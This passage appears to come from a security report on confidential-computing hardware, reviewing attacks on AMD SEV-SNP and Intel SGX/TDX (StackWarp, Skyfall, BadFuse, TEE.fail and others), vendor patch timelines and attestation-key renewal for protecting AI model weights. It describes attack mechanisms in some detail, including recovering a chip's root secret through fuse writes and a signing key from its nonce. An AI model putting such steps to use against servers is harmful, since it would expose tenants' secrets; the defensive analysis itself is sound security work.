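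Mior succeeded in all 1,000 attempts on an EPYC 9135. It also worked with Zen 5's ciphertext hiding turned on. Zen 3 and Zen 4 may also be affected, but the researchers had no machines of either generation whose BIOS they could change. The attack requires control of both the BIOS and the hypervisor, and AMD's threat model for SEV-SNP assumes that an attacker may have both. The researchers describe the flaw as unrelated to Fabricked and to AMD's repair of it.

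### StackWarp and Skyfall

StackWarp corrupts a calculation inside the processor core. A program keeps temporary values and return addresses in an area of memory called the stack, and a register called the stack pointer marks the current position in it. AMD's cores have a circuit, the stack engine, that speeds up changes to this pointer. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues found in *StackWarp* that a hypervisor can use the stack engine to shift the stack pointer of a confidential virtual machine, so that the program reads the wrong data or returns to the wrong place in its code.

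The hypervisor does this by setting an undocumented control bit while running on the same core as the virtual machine, so the attack depends on hyper-threading. Memory encryption and the RMP do not stop it because the virtual machine itself makes the mistaken access. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that the researchers recovered a 2048-bit RSA key from one faulty signature, as Plundervolt had done on Intel's chips. They also bypassed password checks and ran code in the virtual machine's kernel.

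The researchers count Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected, but AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists the EPYC 7001 and 7002, which use Zen 1 and Zen 2, as not affected. This is probably because AMD defines the flaw as corruption inside an SEV-SNP virtual machine, which those chips cannot run. AMD had, however, accepted that CacheWarp worked on these two generations.

Skyfall, an attack from researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, reads data left in the first-level cache. This cache can hold a piece of data in any of several positions, called ways. To save time, the processor predicts the way from a short hash of the address before confirming the full address. If two addresses have the same hash, the processor may briefly work with the wrong data. An earlier group of flaws, Transient Scheduler Attacks, used such collisions between virtual addresses. *SKYFALL* describes how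 the processor uses hashes of physical addresses for some internal accesses, and how these can collide with the hash of a virtual address that the attacker chooses.

The hypervisor gets a secret into the cache by making a confidential virtual machine fail to start. The processor loads part of the machine's saved state before the start fails, then skips the usual clean-up. The researchers recovered register values and a disk encryption key this way. To get the key, they changed the test machine's operating system to pause while the key was in registers. According to The Hacker News, they say a real attacker could instead interrupt the machine repeatedly until the key appeared there.

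Skyfall also exploits gaps in AMD's fix for the Transient Scheduler Attacks, so that fix only partly protected confidential virtual machines. Researchers reported those attacks in June 2024, according to The Hacker News, and AMD disclosed them on July 8, 2025. The microcode update against Skyfall is dated August 12, 2026, about 26 months after the June 2024 report.

### The dates of the seven repairs

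AMD delivers most of these repairs in its package for server makers, and also releases some as separate microcode or security-processor firmware. The table shows when AMD released each repair, which is before server makers publish their BIOS updates.

| Attack | Reported to AMD | Separate patch from AMD | AMD's platform firmware for server makers | Public disclosure | Affected designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
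| RMPocalypse | Not known | Firmware and microcode, date not known | September 4, 2025, for the EPYC 7003 | October 13, 2025 | Zen 3 to Zen 5 |
| StackWarp | Not known | Microcode, July 14, 2025 | June 30 to December 15, 2025 | January 15, 2026 | Zen 3 to Zen 5 in AMD's list |
| Fabricked | August 2025 | None | November 26 to December 15, 2025 | April 14, 2026 | Zen 3 to Zen 5 in AMD's list of repairs |
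| BreakFAST | Not known | None | November 26 to December 15, 2025 | May 12, 2026 | Zen 3 to Zen 5 |
| Staleus | September 2025 | None known | November 26 to December 15, 2025 | June 9, 2026 | Zen 4 and Zen 5 |
| Mior | Not known | Security-processor firmware, August 12, 2026 | Planned for December 2026 | November 2026 | Zen 5, possibly Zen 3 and Zen 4 |
| Skyfall | Not known | Microcode, August 12, 2026 | Planned for November 2026 | November 2026 | EPYC chips with SEV-SNP, designs not known |

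The dates in the BreakFAST row depend on matching BreakFAST to AMD's May bulletin. The package date for RMPocalypse is also indirect, because it comes from combining two sources. A notice from the German server company Thomas-Krenn, *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*, names the firmware package that fixes the flaw on the EPYC 7003, and AMD's StackWarp bulletin gives that package's release date.

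The time from a flaw's report to AMD's release of a repair can be calculated only for Fabricked and Staleus, and only as a range, because the report dates give the month but not the day. AMD took 87 to 136 days to repair Fabricked, depending on the chip and the day of the report. It took 57 to 105 days to repair Staleus, according to the release dates in AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* (2026). Repairs for AMD's embedded chips, which go into equipment such as network devices, took longer. The last of these chips got its Staleus repair on April 13, 2026, at least six months after the report.

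AMD took 83 days to repair an earlier flaw in how its chips handled microcode, and its customers then had 48 days to install the update before the flaw was disclosed. Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability* (2025) dates the report to September 25, 2024, the repair to December 17 and the disclosure to February 3, 2025.

In these three cases, AMD took roughly two to four and a half months to patch its server chips. Intel took six months for Plundervolt and about eight for CacheOut. These are too few cases to show that AMD is faster in general, and the repairs differ in difficulty. Locking a setting is probably easier than changing how a processor handles its internal buffers.

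AMD also released the repairs for Fabricked, BreakFAST and Staleus together. Its bulletins list the same package versions for all three, so an operator who installed that winter's BIOS update closed the flaws before any became public. On Zen 4 servers, the package also contained the platform firmware repair for StackWarp. Counting these repairs as separate examples of a quick release would therefore overstate the evidence.

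### After AMD's release

Separate microcode can reach a server much sooner than a BIOS update. AMD released microcode against StackWarp on July 14, 2025, but its platform package for Zen 4 came 154 days later. Zen 4 operators who update only through the BIOS would have waited at least five months longer than those who loaded the microcode directly. The difference was 52 days on Zen 3, and on Zen 5 the package came out two weeks before the separate microcode.

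AMD gave server makers and operators time to apply its fixes before most of the disclosures. The packages against Fabricked were available 120 to 139 days before the public bulletin, and those against Staleus 176 to 195 days before. A server repaired on the day of disclosure had been exposed to Fabricked for about eight months since the first report, or to Staleus for about nine. Neither figure is a measured average. Many operators may have installed the update earlier, and others may still not have it.

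RMPocalypse became public sooner after its repair, 39 days after AMD released the update package for the EPYC 7003. Microsoft was still repairing AMD servers in its confidential computing service at that point, according to The Hacker News (2025). Owners of affected boards from the server maker Supermicro needed BIOS updates, and AMD was still planning a repair for one of its embedded chips.

Debian, a widely used version of Linux, also distributes AMD's processor updates. Its page *CVE-2025-0033*, which tracks the repair of RMPocalypse, lists a development package numbered for November 18, 2026 as fixed but still marks the packages in two released versions, Debian 12 and 13, as vulnerable. More than a year after disclosure, an operator of those versions could not rely on Debian's package for the repair, though a server with a current BIOS may not need it.

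Mior and Skyfall became public about three months after AMD's separate patches but before all the platform firmware was ready. On November 13, 2026, The Hacker News still described the firmware packages for both as planned. Neither is confirmed to have shipped, so the months in the table are targets. AMD has met such targets before. In January 2026, The Hacker News reported that some embedded chips would get StackWarp firmware in April, and AMD now dates that release to February 2. Even if AMD meets its December target for Mior, server makers will have to build and publish their own updates.

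A developer who wants to refuse unpatched servers also needs to know which version numbers to look for in attestation reports. AMD published these numbers for Fabricked at disclosure. For StackWarp, it added them on February 27, 2026, six weeks after disclosure, although for most chips they are the last two digits of the microcode version. For BreakFAST, AMD removed the numbers from its bulletin on September 24, 2026, without giving a reason. The BreakFAST fix comes in the same packages as the Fabricked fix, but AMD does not say that the Fabricked numbers also prove protection against BreakFAST.

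### Quick repairs and repeated breaks

The record can be read as a success for updates. AMD had a patch for the main server chips before each of the seven disclosures. As far as anyone has shown, an attacker can't use any of these flaws to break an older machine that is fully updated, so by that test none of them needed new chips. The fixes for Fabricked and BreakFAST close off a dangerous setting, as Intel's lock on the voltage interface did.

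Each of these intervals measures a single flaw, but a developer cares whether any flaw is open, and on Zen 5 the open periods overlapped. The EPYC 9135 went on sale on October 10, 2024, and Staleus remained open on it until AMD's package of November 26, 2025. Mior worked on firmware from before and after that winter's repair of Fabricked, and AMD did not release firmware against it until August 12, 2026. If the launch firmware already contained the flaw behind Staleus, as seems likely, an attacker who knew of both Staleus and Mior could have broken even a promptly updated server at any time in its first 22 months.

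That calculation uses hindsight, because neither flaw was public during that time. But it shows why short patch times are weak evidence of how long a guarantee has held. A key service cannot refuse servers because of a flaw that nobody has reported.

The five attacks on the security processor also exploit a common weakness. AMD keeps the table that protects memory, the RMP, in ordinary memory, and a separate processor writes it through caches and a network that untrusted software can influence. The repairs close one opening at a time. The BreakFAST paper describes its own targeted repairs as a stopgap and calls for stronger defences in the architecture. Other flaws near the same mechanism support this view. A February bulletin by AMD (2025) lists two ways for a privileged attacker to bypass RMP checks through the unit that controls devices' access to memory. Another by AMD (2026), from the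 following February, describes missing checks related to the RMP's initialisation.

All five attacks came from the same university, and several from the same two researchers, so their number partly reflects where people looked and not only how flawed SEV-SNP is. Once a group has worked out how AMD's undocumented fabric operates, it can find further flaws in it more easily. According to *Staleus*, its attack does not apply to Intel TDX, which does not rely on a separate security processor in this way, but this does not mean that TDX has fewer flaws.

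Still, five breaks with different causes in 13 months make a sixth quite likely, and changing the design seems to me better than relying on further patches. Firmware could make some of that change, for example by locking, before SEV-SNP starts, every fabric setting that affects the security processor. This works only for settings that the hardware can lock. A route to memory that the main cores cannot alter would probably require a new chip.

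AMD's bulletins on these flaws cover core designs up to Zen 5 and do not mention Zen 6, the next one, so they give no reason to assume that a Zen 6 server would be free of similar flaws. AMD does advertise circuit changes when it has made them. In *SNPeek*, its response to another set of attacks, AMD points to ciphertext hiding and a feature that protects performance counters, both introduced with Zen 5. For Zen 6, a buyer would need a similar statement about the RMP, specifically on whether software on the main cores can still change how the security processor reaches memory.

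## Attestation keys: renewing trust after a patch, and losing the root secret

Patching every server stops an attacker from using the flaw again, but an attacker who has already stolen an attestation key can still use any computer to sign reports that describe a healthy machine. Foreshadow and SGAxe both extracted such keys. After a patch, an AI developer's key service must therefore be able to tell patched servers from unpatched ones, and the patched servers need new keys that nobody could have stolen through the old flaw.

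Intel and AMD tie attestation keys to version numbers to renew trust after a patch. A patched server gets a key that an unpatched one cannot produce, so verifiers can refuse the old key. The chip derives each new key from its root secret, so an attacker who has copied that secret can derive the new keys too.

### Intel's TCB recovery, step by step

Intel gives each trusted component, such as the microcode or the TDX module, a patch version, and calls the combination of these versions the TCB level. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, a guide for companies that run TDX servers, describes how a recovery moves a server to a new level:

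1. Intel publishes the updates and, in most cases, raises the level that it enforces.
2. The operator installs the updates. If they include BIOS code, or microcode that the BIOS loads, the operator also reboots the server.
3. If the updates changed anything in the BIOS, the operator registers the server with Intel again. The BIOS prepares a file that describes the server's processors and contains their shared keys in encrypted form. Intel's registration service uses the file to recognise genuine processors.
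4. The operator downloads a new certificate for the server and stores it in a local cache. The server needs it to produce reports at the new level.
5. The verifier downloads Intel's new reference data and compares each report with it.

A server can therefore have every patch and still look out of date because its operator skipped the third or fourth step. The verifier's reference data can also be out of date. Each copy expires 30 days after download, so a verifier that downloaded one the day before a recovery can keep using it for almost a month.

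The 12-month delay on Intel's default "standard" schedule matters much more. Intel aims for two recoveries a year, so a verifier on that schedule is usually about two recoveries behind. The dates below come from Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* and, for recovery 18, from an older edition.

| Recovery | New reference data for "early" verifiers | The same data for "standard" verifiers |
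|---|---|---|
| 18 | November 12, 2024 | November 12, 2025 |
| 19 | May 13, 2025 | May 13, 2026 |
| 20 | August 12, 2025 | August 12, 2026 |
| 21 (TDX only) | February 10, 2026 | February 10, 2027 |

From February 10 to May 13, 2026, a standard verifier was three recoveries behind and used data that Intel had first published at least 15 months earlier. But not every recovery affects every processor. Among TDX servers, for example, recovery 19 affected only one family of Xeon 6 chips.

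Even verifiers on the early schedule may not want to refuse every outdated server. Intel says an out-of-date status is relatively common after a recovery, and that a workload's owner may have to accept it, within well-defined limits, to keep the business running. A developer protecting weights could set those limits by the number of days since disclosure and the kind of flaw. But from recovery 18 in November 2024 until a release in late 2025, the list of flaws reported by Intel's verification software could leave out flaws in the TDX module, although the overall status was correct. Intel also had to correct its reference data for recovery 19, so that several SGX processors needed only a microcode update that the operating system can load. Operators then had to fetch new certificates and verifiers had to refresh their caches, according to Intel.

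Attestation can also force old machines out of use. When a processor's regular updates end, Intel may sell further ones. Intel stops giving machines with that processor a positive attestation result at the first recovery after the whole servicing period ends. A verifier that follows the newest reference data will then refuse them, even if nobody has found a new flaw.

### SGX.Fail and two services that trusted vulnerable machines

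*SoK: SGX.Fail*, a study led by Stephan van Schaik, recorded when six motherboard makers posted BIOS updates for six well-known flaws affecting SGX. The makers took about 52 days after a flaw was published to cover half of their product lines. The researchers could not measure how many owners installed the updates, but suspected that many machines never received them.

Intel's own part could take longer. ÆPIC Leak became public in August 2022, and Intel first planned the TCB recovery for March 7, 2023 at the latest. It later moved the date up to November 29, 2022, but the recovery for some popular servers and desktops did not come until January. For three to five months after disclosure, a verifier could not use attestation to tell patched machines from unpatched ones.

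The researchers exploited this gap on Secret Network, a blockchain that runs its users' programs in SGX enclaves to keep their transactions private. They registered a server with a Rocket Lake processor, an Intel generation to which they had extended ÆPIC Leak. They lacked the deposit of about $35,100 required to validate transactions, but registration still gave their enclave a copy of the network's master secret. They extracted the secret and could then decrypt the internal state of every program on the network.

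Secret Network then stopped accepting machines vulnerable to ÆPIC Leak, but this did not replace the stolen secret, which the network's design made difficult to change. A new secret would have protected only future transactions, because anyone with the old one could still decrypt past transactions. Similarly, a developer can stop sending model weights to vulnerable servers, but this does not make weights that have already been copied secret again.

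PowerDVD, the only program licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on a PC, uses an enclave to protect the keys that decrypt the discs. It accepted machines that Intel's attestation flagged as out of date, whereas Intel had not yet flagged the machine that Secret Network accepted. Customers would have had to update their BIOS to keep watching films, and PowerDVD's maker chose not to require this. The researchers could therefore use an attack as old as Foreshadow to take an attestation key from an unpatched machine, and they then extracted disc keys from PowerDVD's enclaves. They expected PowerDVD to keep trusting unpatched machines even after they reported the problem.

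With a stolen attestation key, the researchers could also run commercial enclaves unprotected in an emulator on AMD, Arm and Apple processors. Revoking stolen keys one by one slowed attestation under Intel's older group-signature scheme, because the time needed grew with the number of revoked machines. The researchers estimated that someone who published keys from about 720,000 machines in one group could make each attestation in that group take about an hour. This would cost around $36 million, or $50 a machine.

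Two services are too few to show how often verifiers ignore outdated machines, and the researchers had reason to pick ones they could break. PowerDVD is also an extreme case, since it is a consumer product whose maker has no influence over its customers' computers. An AI developer that rents servers from a few cloud companies can demand updates in its contracts. But when much of its rented capacity is out of date, it must still choose between accepting those machines and making users wait.

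### AMD's versioned key

AMD moved part of the renewal into the chip itself. SEV-SNP signs attestation reports with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which changes with the firmware version. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe how the EPYC 7003, code-named Milan, derives it. Version numbers run from 0 to 255, and each has a secret number called a seed. The seed for version 255 is the root secret. The chip gets every other seed by applying a hash function *H*, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, to the seed one version higher:

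> S₂₅₅ = root secret
>
> Sᵢ₋₁ = H(Sᵢ)

For example, suppose version numbers stop at 4, the root secret is 12, and the hash of a number is the last two digits of its square. AMD has released versions 1, 2 and 3.

| Version | Seed | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 4, not released | 12 | The root secret |
| 3 | 44 | 12² = 144 |
| 2 | 36 | 44² = 1,936 |
| 1 | 96 | 36² = 1,296 |

When a server starts with version 1, the security processor's boot ROM calculates 44, then 36, then 96. It locks the root secret against reading, erases 44 and 36, and passes 96 to the firmware. An attacker who breaks into version 1 gets 96 and can sign reports as version 1. Signing as version 2 requires 36, which the attacker cannot calculate from 96, because the squares of 14, 36, 64 and 86 all end in 96. An attacker could try every number in this small example, but the real seeds are 256 bits long, so there are too many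 to try.

The calculation is easy in the other direction. A server on version 3 can compute 36 and 96 from its own seed of 44, and AMD uses this to let an updated server sign for a verifier that still expects an older version. If a new seed leaks, the older ones are therefore exposed too, but a verifier that has moved to a newer version rejects signatures from the older versions.

The EPYC 7003 builds this chain three times, for the security processor's bootloader, the SEV firmware and the microcode. Each stage starts from a seed derived by the previous one, so the final key depends on all three version numbers. The verifier uses the chip's identity and these versions to fetch a matching certificate from AMD. If AMD fixes a flaw and raises the version number, the verifier can require the new version and reject an attacker who has the old key.

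A thief who knows that the root secret is 12 can calculate every row of the table, including the one for version 4, and the keys for any new versions AMD releases. Cloud companies can use their own signing key instead of the VCEK, but this is no safer because the VCEK protects that key on its way to the chip.

### A static key and a voltage glitch

SEV and SEV-ES had no such chain. Each chip signed its reports with one Chip Endorsement Key that never changed, and the firmware version was only a number in the report. As Shen and Qin recount, Robert Buhren, Christian Werling and Jean-Pierre Seifert showed in 2019 that an attacker could install old, vulnerable firmware, run their own code on the security processor and read out the key. The attacker could then sign a report that claimed any firmware version.

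AMD could fix the vulnerable firmware, but the fix didn't protect tenants, because the operator could reinstall the old firmware, extract the key and use it to forge proof of running the new version. No update could replace the key, because the chip derived it from a secret set at manufacture. SEV-SNP, introduced with the EPYC 7003 in March 2021, fixed the problem. Newer chips still contain the static key to support older virtual machines, and its public half serves as the chip's identity number.

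Later in 2021, Buhren, Seifert and two other researchers got past the new scheme by making the chip's voltage drop while the boot ROM checked a firmware signature. They did this by sending their own commands to the voltage regulator, as VoltPillager had done on Intel boards. The boot ROM then accepted their firmware, which they had labelled with the highest possible version number. In the example above, that is version 4, whose seed is the root secret itself. The attack worked on chips from Zen 1 to Zen 3, so it affected both the old static key and the new versioned one.

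The check that failed is in the boot ROM, so AMD could not change it on chips it had sold. The attack normally requires opening the server, which puts it outside the usual threat model of confidential computing. But an attacker who has had physical access to the chip once, perhaps as its previous owner, can forge its attestation reports for as long as verifiers accept that chip.

A customer, Elod, raised this problem on Intel's forum after other researchers had read attestation keys from the memory bus. In the thread *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, Elod pointed out that someone could steal a second-hand processor's key months or years before the processor is installed, and asked which recovery procedure Intel supports and how soon verifiers would reject the stolen key. The thread shows no reply.

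### The root secret of EPYC Milan, taken by software

In 2026, Shen and Qin extracted the root secret of an EPYC 7413, a Milan chip, without touching the hardware. They needed control of the host and the ability to rewrite the memory chip that holds the BIOS. SEV-SNP's threat model assumes the attacker has both. They rewrote the chip through the server's remote-management controller.

The first step of the attack, MilanLaunchy, runs the attacker's code on the security processor. AMD had encrypted some of Milan's early firmware. The boot ROM checked AMD's signature on the encrypted file but not the decrypted contents, so changing the decryption key turns a correctly signed file into different instructions. AMD had added a check on the key, but it relied on a secret that is identical in all Milan chips, so anyone who gets the secret from one chip can defeat the check on the others.

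Decrypting with the wrong key turns nearly all the firmware into garbage, but Shen and Qin needed to control only the first instruction, which made the processor jump to their own code. The boot ROM had earlier copied that code into memory and rejected it because it had no valid signature, but did not erase it.

First-generation chips did not have this flaw because AMD signed the decrypted firmware. Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips check the decrypted contents against a signed hash. The flaw was introduced in a newer design, as ÆPIC Leak was in Intel's Ice Lake.

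AMD had disclosed the decryption flaw in 2021, without technical details. It could not repair the boot ROM, and Milan cannot stop an operator from installing old bootloaders, so the flaw is permanently exploitable on these chips. AMD instead stopped shipping encrypted firmware and raised the bootloader's version number. Shen and Qin found the version increase effective on its own. Their code still ran, but the boot ROM gave it only the seed for the lowest version, and they could not calculate the seeds for newer versions from it. Because of the hash chain, the flaw could not harm tenants who checked the version.

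BadFuse, their second step, removes that protection by attacking the fuses that store the root secret. Once the boot ROM has used these fuses, it locks them against reading but not against writing. The security processor's firmware also includes a function for burning fuses, which AMD provided so that server makers could tie a chip to their own boards.

Shen and Qin found two ways to use this. In the first, they burn the fingerprint of their own public key into fuses reserved for a custom key, and the boot ROM then accepts firmware they signed themselves. They label it version 255 and receive the root secret.

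The second way recovers the secret one bit at a time. Burning a fuse can turn a 0 into a 1 but leaves a 1 unchanged. The attacker burns one bit, restarts the server and checks whether the attestation key has changed. If it has, the bit was 0; otherwise it was 1. After 256 rounds, the attacker knows the whole secret. By then every bit in the chip is 1, so the chip can no longer sign with its original key, but the attacker can do so on any other computer.

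### "No action" from AMD

Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy on January 6, 2026. AMD asked them to keep it secret until February 24 and then until May 12, because the flaw also affected its Threadripper PRO workstation chips. These have the same boot ROM but no versioned key, so their owners cannot detect the attack through attestation. AMD advised those owners to secure the BIOS memory chip, if necessary by rewriting it with an official image.

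The report on BadFuse followed on April 8. AMD answered on April 29 that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary on this ticket". AMD argued that the attack first needs MilanLaunchy, which exploits a flaw AMD had already disclosed.

AMD is right about the dependency, but the 2021 repair no longer works because BadFuse reaches the newer keys. The repair only kept code running on the security processor from reaching those keys, and did not stop anyone from running code there. An attacker with a copied root secret can now send a tenant on an EPYC 7003 a forged report that is indistinguishable from a genuine one, even if the tenant checks the version number as AMD recommends.

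AMD had few options for the chips it had already sold. Shen and Qin propose three kinds of defence, nearly all of which mean changing the boot ROM or the circuits:

- The boot ROM could drop support for custom keys, which would block the first method.
- The chip could mix the signer's public key, or a hash of the firmware itself, into the key derivation, so that foreign firmware gets a useless key. Using the firmware's hash would cost AMD the ability to sign for older versions and to ship several releases under one version number.
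- The fuse controller could refuse to write to the fuses that hold the root secret.

A firmware update might protect existing chips, but only against the second method. Milan includes an error-correcting code and a checksum that would detect changes to the root secret, but AMD left both turned off. Turning them on requires burning fuses, which firmware could perhaps do. Shen and Qin did not try this on chips already in use, and it would work only if AMD had stored the check data at manufacture. A hostile operator could also copy the secret before installing the update, and later attestation reports would not show whether this had happened.

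By the test applied to the earlier attacks, this flaw needs a new chip. An attacker within the threat model can break a fully updated EPYC 7003, while the published attack fails on the EPYC 9004 and 9005, where MilanLaunchy does not work. Shen and Qin examined only Milan, so it is unknown whether the newer chips protect their fuses against writing. This matters because AMD warned in May 2026 of another flaw that could let an attacker run code on the security processors of Zen 4 and Zen 5. If an operator can return those chips to the vulnerable firmware, and if their fuses can be written as Milan's can, the firmware update will not be enough there either.

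### EntrySign, a ROM flaw that AMD could repair

A flaw in permanent code can sometimes be fixed without replacing the chip. Google researchers reported one such flaw, EntrySign, and AMD repaired it within 83 days. The microcode loader in the CPU's ROM did not verify signatures properly, so an administrator could load malicious microcode and break the protection of confidential virtual machines. EntrySign affected every EPYC generation from the 7001 to the 9005.

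AMD could not rewrite the loader, but it released microcode that helps prevent malicious updates from loading. AMD does not explain how, but presumably the new microcode, once loaded, takes over checking later updates. That alone would not stop a hostile operator, who could load malicious microcode and never install AMD's.

The tenant's protection comes from attestation. For the EPYC 7003 and 9004, the bulletin lists new SEV firmware along with the microcode. It also gives the minimum version number a tenant should look for in the attestation report, which is 24 for the 7003 and 23 for the 9004. The security processor, which runs this firmware and derives the attestation keys, does not use the CPU's faulty loader. Microcode is the last stage in the chain of keys, so the earlier stages were sound and could withhold the new key from a server without the repair. In Milan's case, the weakness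 was in the boot ROM and the fuses, where the chain starts, so there was no sound stage before them.

AMD's fix for EntrySign had gaps. AMD also released microcode for the EPYC 7001 and 7002, but tenants on those chips can't get an SEV-SNP report to confirm that the operator installed it. AMD added the EPYC 9005 to the list of affected products only on April 7, 2025, two months after disclosure, with a firmware package planned for that month. Loading later microcode on a running server now requires a recent BIOS and fails with an error on an older one. If someone has extracted the root secret of an EPYC 7003, a tenant can no longer rely on the number 24 in a report from that chip.

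### Losses that only replacement can cure

What an owner has to replace depends on which secret the attacker took and whether the same attack would work on the next chip.

| What the attacker has | What restores trust |
|---|---|
| An attestation key tied to an old version | An update with a new key, once verifiers refuse the old version |
| The root secret of one chip, taken by someone who no longer has access | Another chip, which may be the same model |
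| A static key or root secret that any operator can extract | A chip of a later design |
| The model weights | Nothing |

The second row covers a processor that a previous owner glitched before selling it. A new processor of the same model has a different root secret, so replacing the old one is enough if the developer trusts the current operator not to open the server. Replacement doesn't help against the operator of an EPYC 7003, who can extract the new chip's secret with the same software.

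The developer may also not know that a chip needs replacing, because a report forged with a copied root secret carries a valid signature, a current version number and a genuine certificate from AMD. A developer who refused only the chips known to be compromised would still accept those whose secrets had been copied without anyone noticing. A developer who does not trust the operator therefore has to refuse the entire EPYC 7003 generation for SEV-SNP, including servers that nobody has attacked.

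## When the vendor says the attack is out of scope

Intel and AMD have declined to issue fixes for one group of attacks. In most of these, the attacker opens the server and places an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and a memory module. Both companies reply that they do not promise that their products will withstand an attacker with this access. The researchers who demonstrated the attacks object that customers buy confidential computing to protect themselves from the server's operator, who can easily open the server.

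The attacks exploit two weaknesses in how server processors encrypt memory. The encryption turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext every time. It also lacks freshness, the guarantee that data read from memory is the latest version written.

### How early SGX detected old data

Suppose an enclave counts wrong passwords and locks itself after three. An attacker with access to the memory copies the encrypted block that holds the count while the count is still zero, then restores that copy after each guess. The block decrypts correctly because the enclave wrote it earlier. Storing an authentication tag beside the block would not help, since the attacker can restore the old tag too. To detect the swap, the processor has to store some data where the attacker cannot reach it.

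The first SGX chips protected data in external memory with a circuit called the Memory Encryption Engine. According to *Memory encryption for general-purpose processors*, a journal article about the engine, Intel built it to protect the data's confidentiality, integrity and freshness. Gueron (2016), in *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors*, states the engine's underlying assumption that the security perimeter includes only the inside of the processor package.

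The engine gives each 64-byte block of data a counter, which it raises at every write and uses to compute the block's tag. An old block fails the check because its tag was computed with an earlier count. There are too many counters to keep on the chip, so most are in main memory, where an attacker could restore old ones too. The engine therefore protects the counters with more counters. Conference slides by Gueron (2016) show how eight 56-bit counters and a 56-bit tag fit into one 64-byte block. A single counter on the next level covers that block, so each level is an eighth the size of the one below, and the top level is on the chip.

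If an attacker restores an old data block, it no longer matches its counter. If they restore the old counter too, the tag on the block of counters no longer matches the next level. The same happens at every level up to the chip, where the attacker cannot restore anything.

### Why server chips dropped the tree

Intel gave up this tree of counters when it brought SGX to large servers. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in March 2021) explains why. Customers had begun to put whole applications into enclaves, which takes far more protected memory than a small piece of code that handles secrets. Adding counters on the chip increases the protected memory only in proportion to the number of counters. Adding a level to the tree multiplies the protected memory by eight, but the processor must then fetch one more level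 from memory when it checks a block.

According to *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, the change aimed to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB, a factor of 2,048. Three more levels would raise the limit by a factor of only 512, so a terabyte would need four. Storing a 56-bit counter and a 56-bit tag for every 64-byte block would also add about 22% to the size of the data, or 224 GB for a terabyte, before counting the upper levels.

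According to Johnson and colleagues, encryption without the integrity tree adds only a small delay to each memory access. Intel used AES-XTS, which stores no counters. To stop hostile software from tampering with enclave memory, Intel marks each protected block with a spare bit in the error-correcting memory. Firmware also checks at start-up that no two protected addresses map to the same memory location. But Intel kept replay protection on the link between processors, so a two-processor server can detect a replayed message on that link but not a replayed block from its own memory modules.

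De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025), in *BadRAM*, compare what the encryption in each product guarantees:

| TEE | Confidentiality | Integrity | Freshness | Suits large memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early SGX | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| SGX on large servers | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Intel TDX | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Yes | No | No | Yes |

These entries cover only encryption. SEV-SNP protects integrity against the hypervisor with the Reverse Map Table (RMP), which checks addresses. The entry for TDX integrity also overstates the protection, because the default of TDX's two modes does not detect every change to the ciphertext.

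### Two addresses for one memory cell

A memory module carries a small chip that stores the module's size for the server to read. BadRAM, disclosed in December 2024, changes the stored size so that the module appears larger. If a 16 GB module appears to hold 32 GB, the processor uses addresses that the module does not have, and address 19 GB may lead to the same cell as address 3 GB. A second address for the same cell is called an alias.

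The RMP has a separate entry for each address. If a virtual machine owns the page at 3 GB and the hypervisor owns the one at 19 GB, the hypervisor can save and restore the machine's encrypted data through its own page, and the RMP check still passes. De Meulemeester and colleagues used this to break SEV-SNP's attestation with about $10 of equipment and one-time physical access to the memory module. ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data* quotes them as saying they could insert backdoors into any SEV-protected virtual machine.

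AMD fixed this one. Its bulletin, *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, lists packages it gave server makers in July and August 2024 and new SEV firmware dated October 1, 70 days before disclosure. The server now searches for aliases when it starts, and a bit in the attestation report shows the tenant that the search found none. Intel's server chips already had a similar check.

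The check runs only at start-up, which the BadRAM researchers had described as a possible weakness in May 2025. Four months later, some of them published Battering RAM, an attack that creates the alias after start-up. An interposer passes memory traffic through unchanged while the server starts, then switches two address lines on command. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, puts the interposer's cost at under $50. The attack could read and write SGX enclave memory in plain text and falsify attestation on SEV-SNP. Johnson and colleagues had written in 2021 that no hardware could be added to detect aliases within the protected region while the server was running.

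### Recognising a key by its ciphertext

WireTap, published in autumn 2025, uses an interposer that only records memory traffic. The attacker then builds a dictionary of ciphertexts, as CIPHERLEAKS did from the hypervisor. WireTap extracted an SGX attestation key in about 45 minutes with equipment costing less than $1,000, according to Particle.news' *WireTap Attack Steals Intel SGX Attestation Keys via DDR4 Interposer*.

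Battering RAM and WireTap worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail, published on October 28, 2025 by the same group as WireTap, reads DDR5, the type in newer servers. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. It could read only one of the server's 16 or more memory channels, so they worked out how the processor spreads addresses across the modules and had the operating system place the data they wanted on that channel.

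They aimed at the key with which Intel's software certifies attestation keys on each machine. To sign something with an elliptic-curve key *d*, a program picks a fresh secret number *k* and publishes two numbers, *r* and *s*. If *z* is the hash of the message and *n* a public constant, then:

> s · k = z + r · d (mod n)

Anyone who learns *k* can solve this for *d*. With *n* = 13, *z* = 4, *r* = 3 and *s* = 12, an attacker who knows that *k* = 7 can work out that 84 and 4 + 3*d* leave the same remainder when divided by 13, so *d* is 5.

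The program processes *k* a few bits at a time, and for each group of bits it uses one entry from a table it has just computed. The researchers recorded the ciphertexts of the entries, matched them to the ones the program later used, and recovered *k* from a single signature. Programmers usually prevent such leaks with constant-time code, which accesses memory in the same order whatever the secret is. That does not help here, because the ciphertext still reveals which values the program handles.

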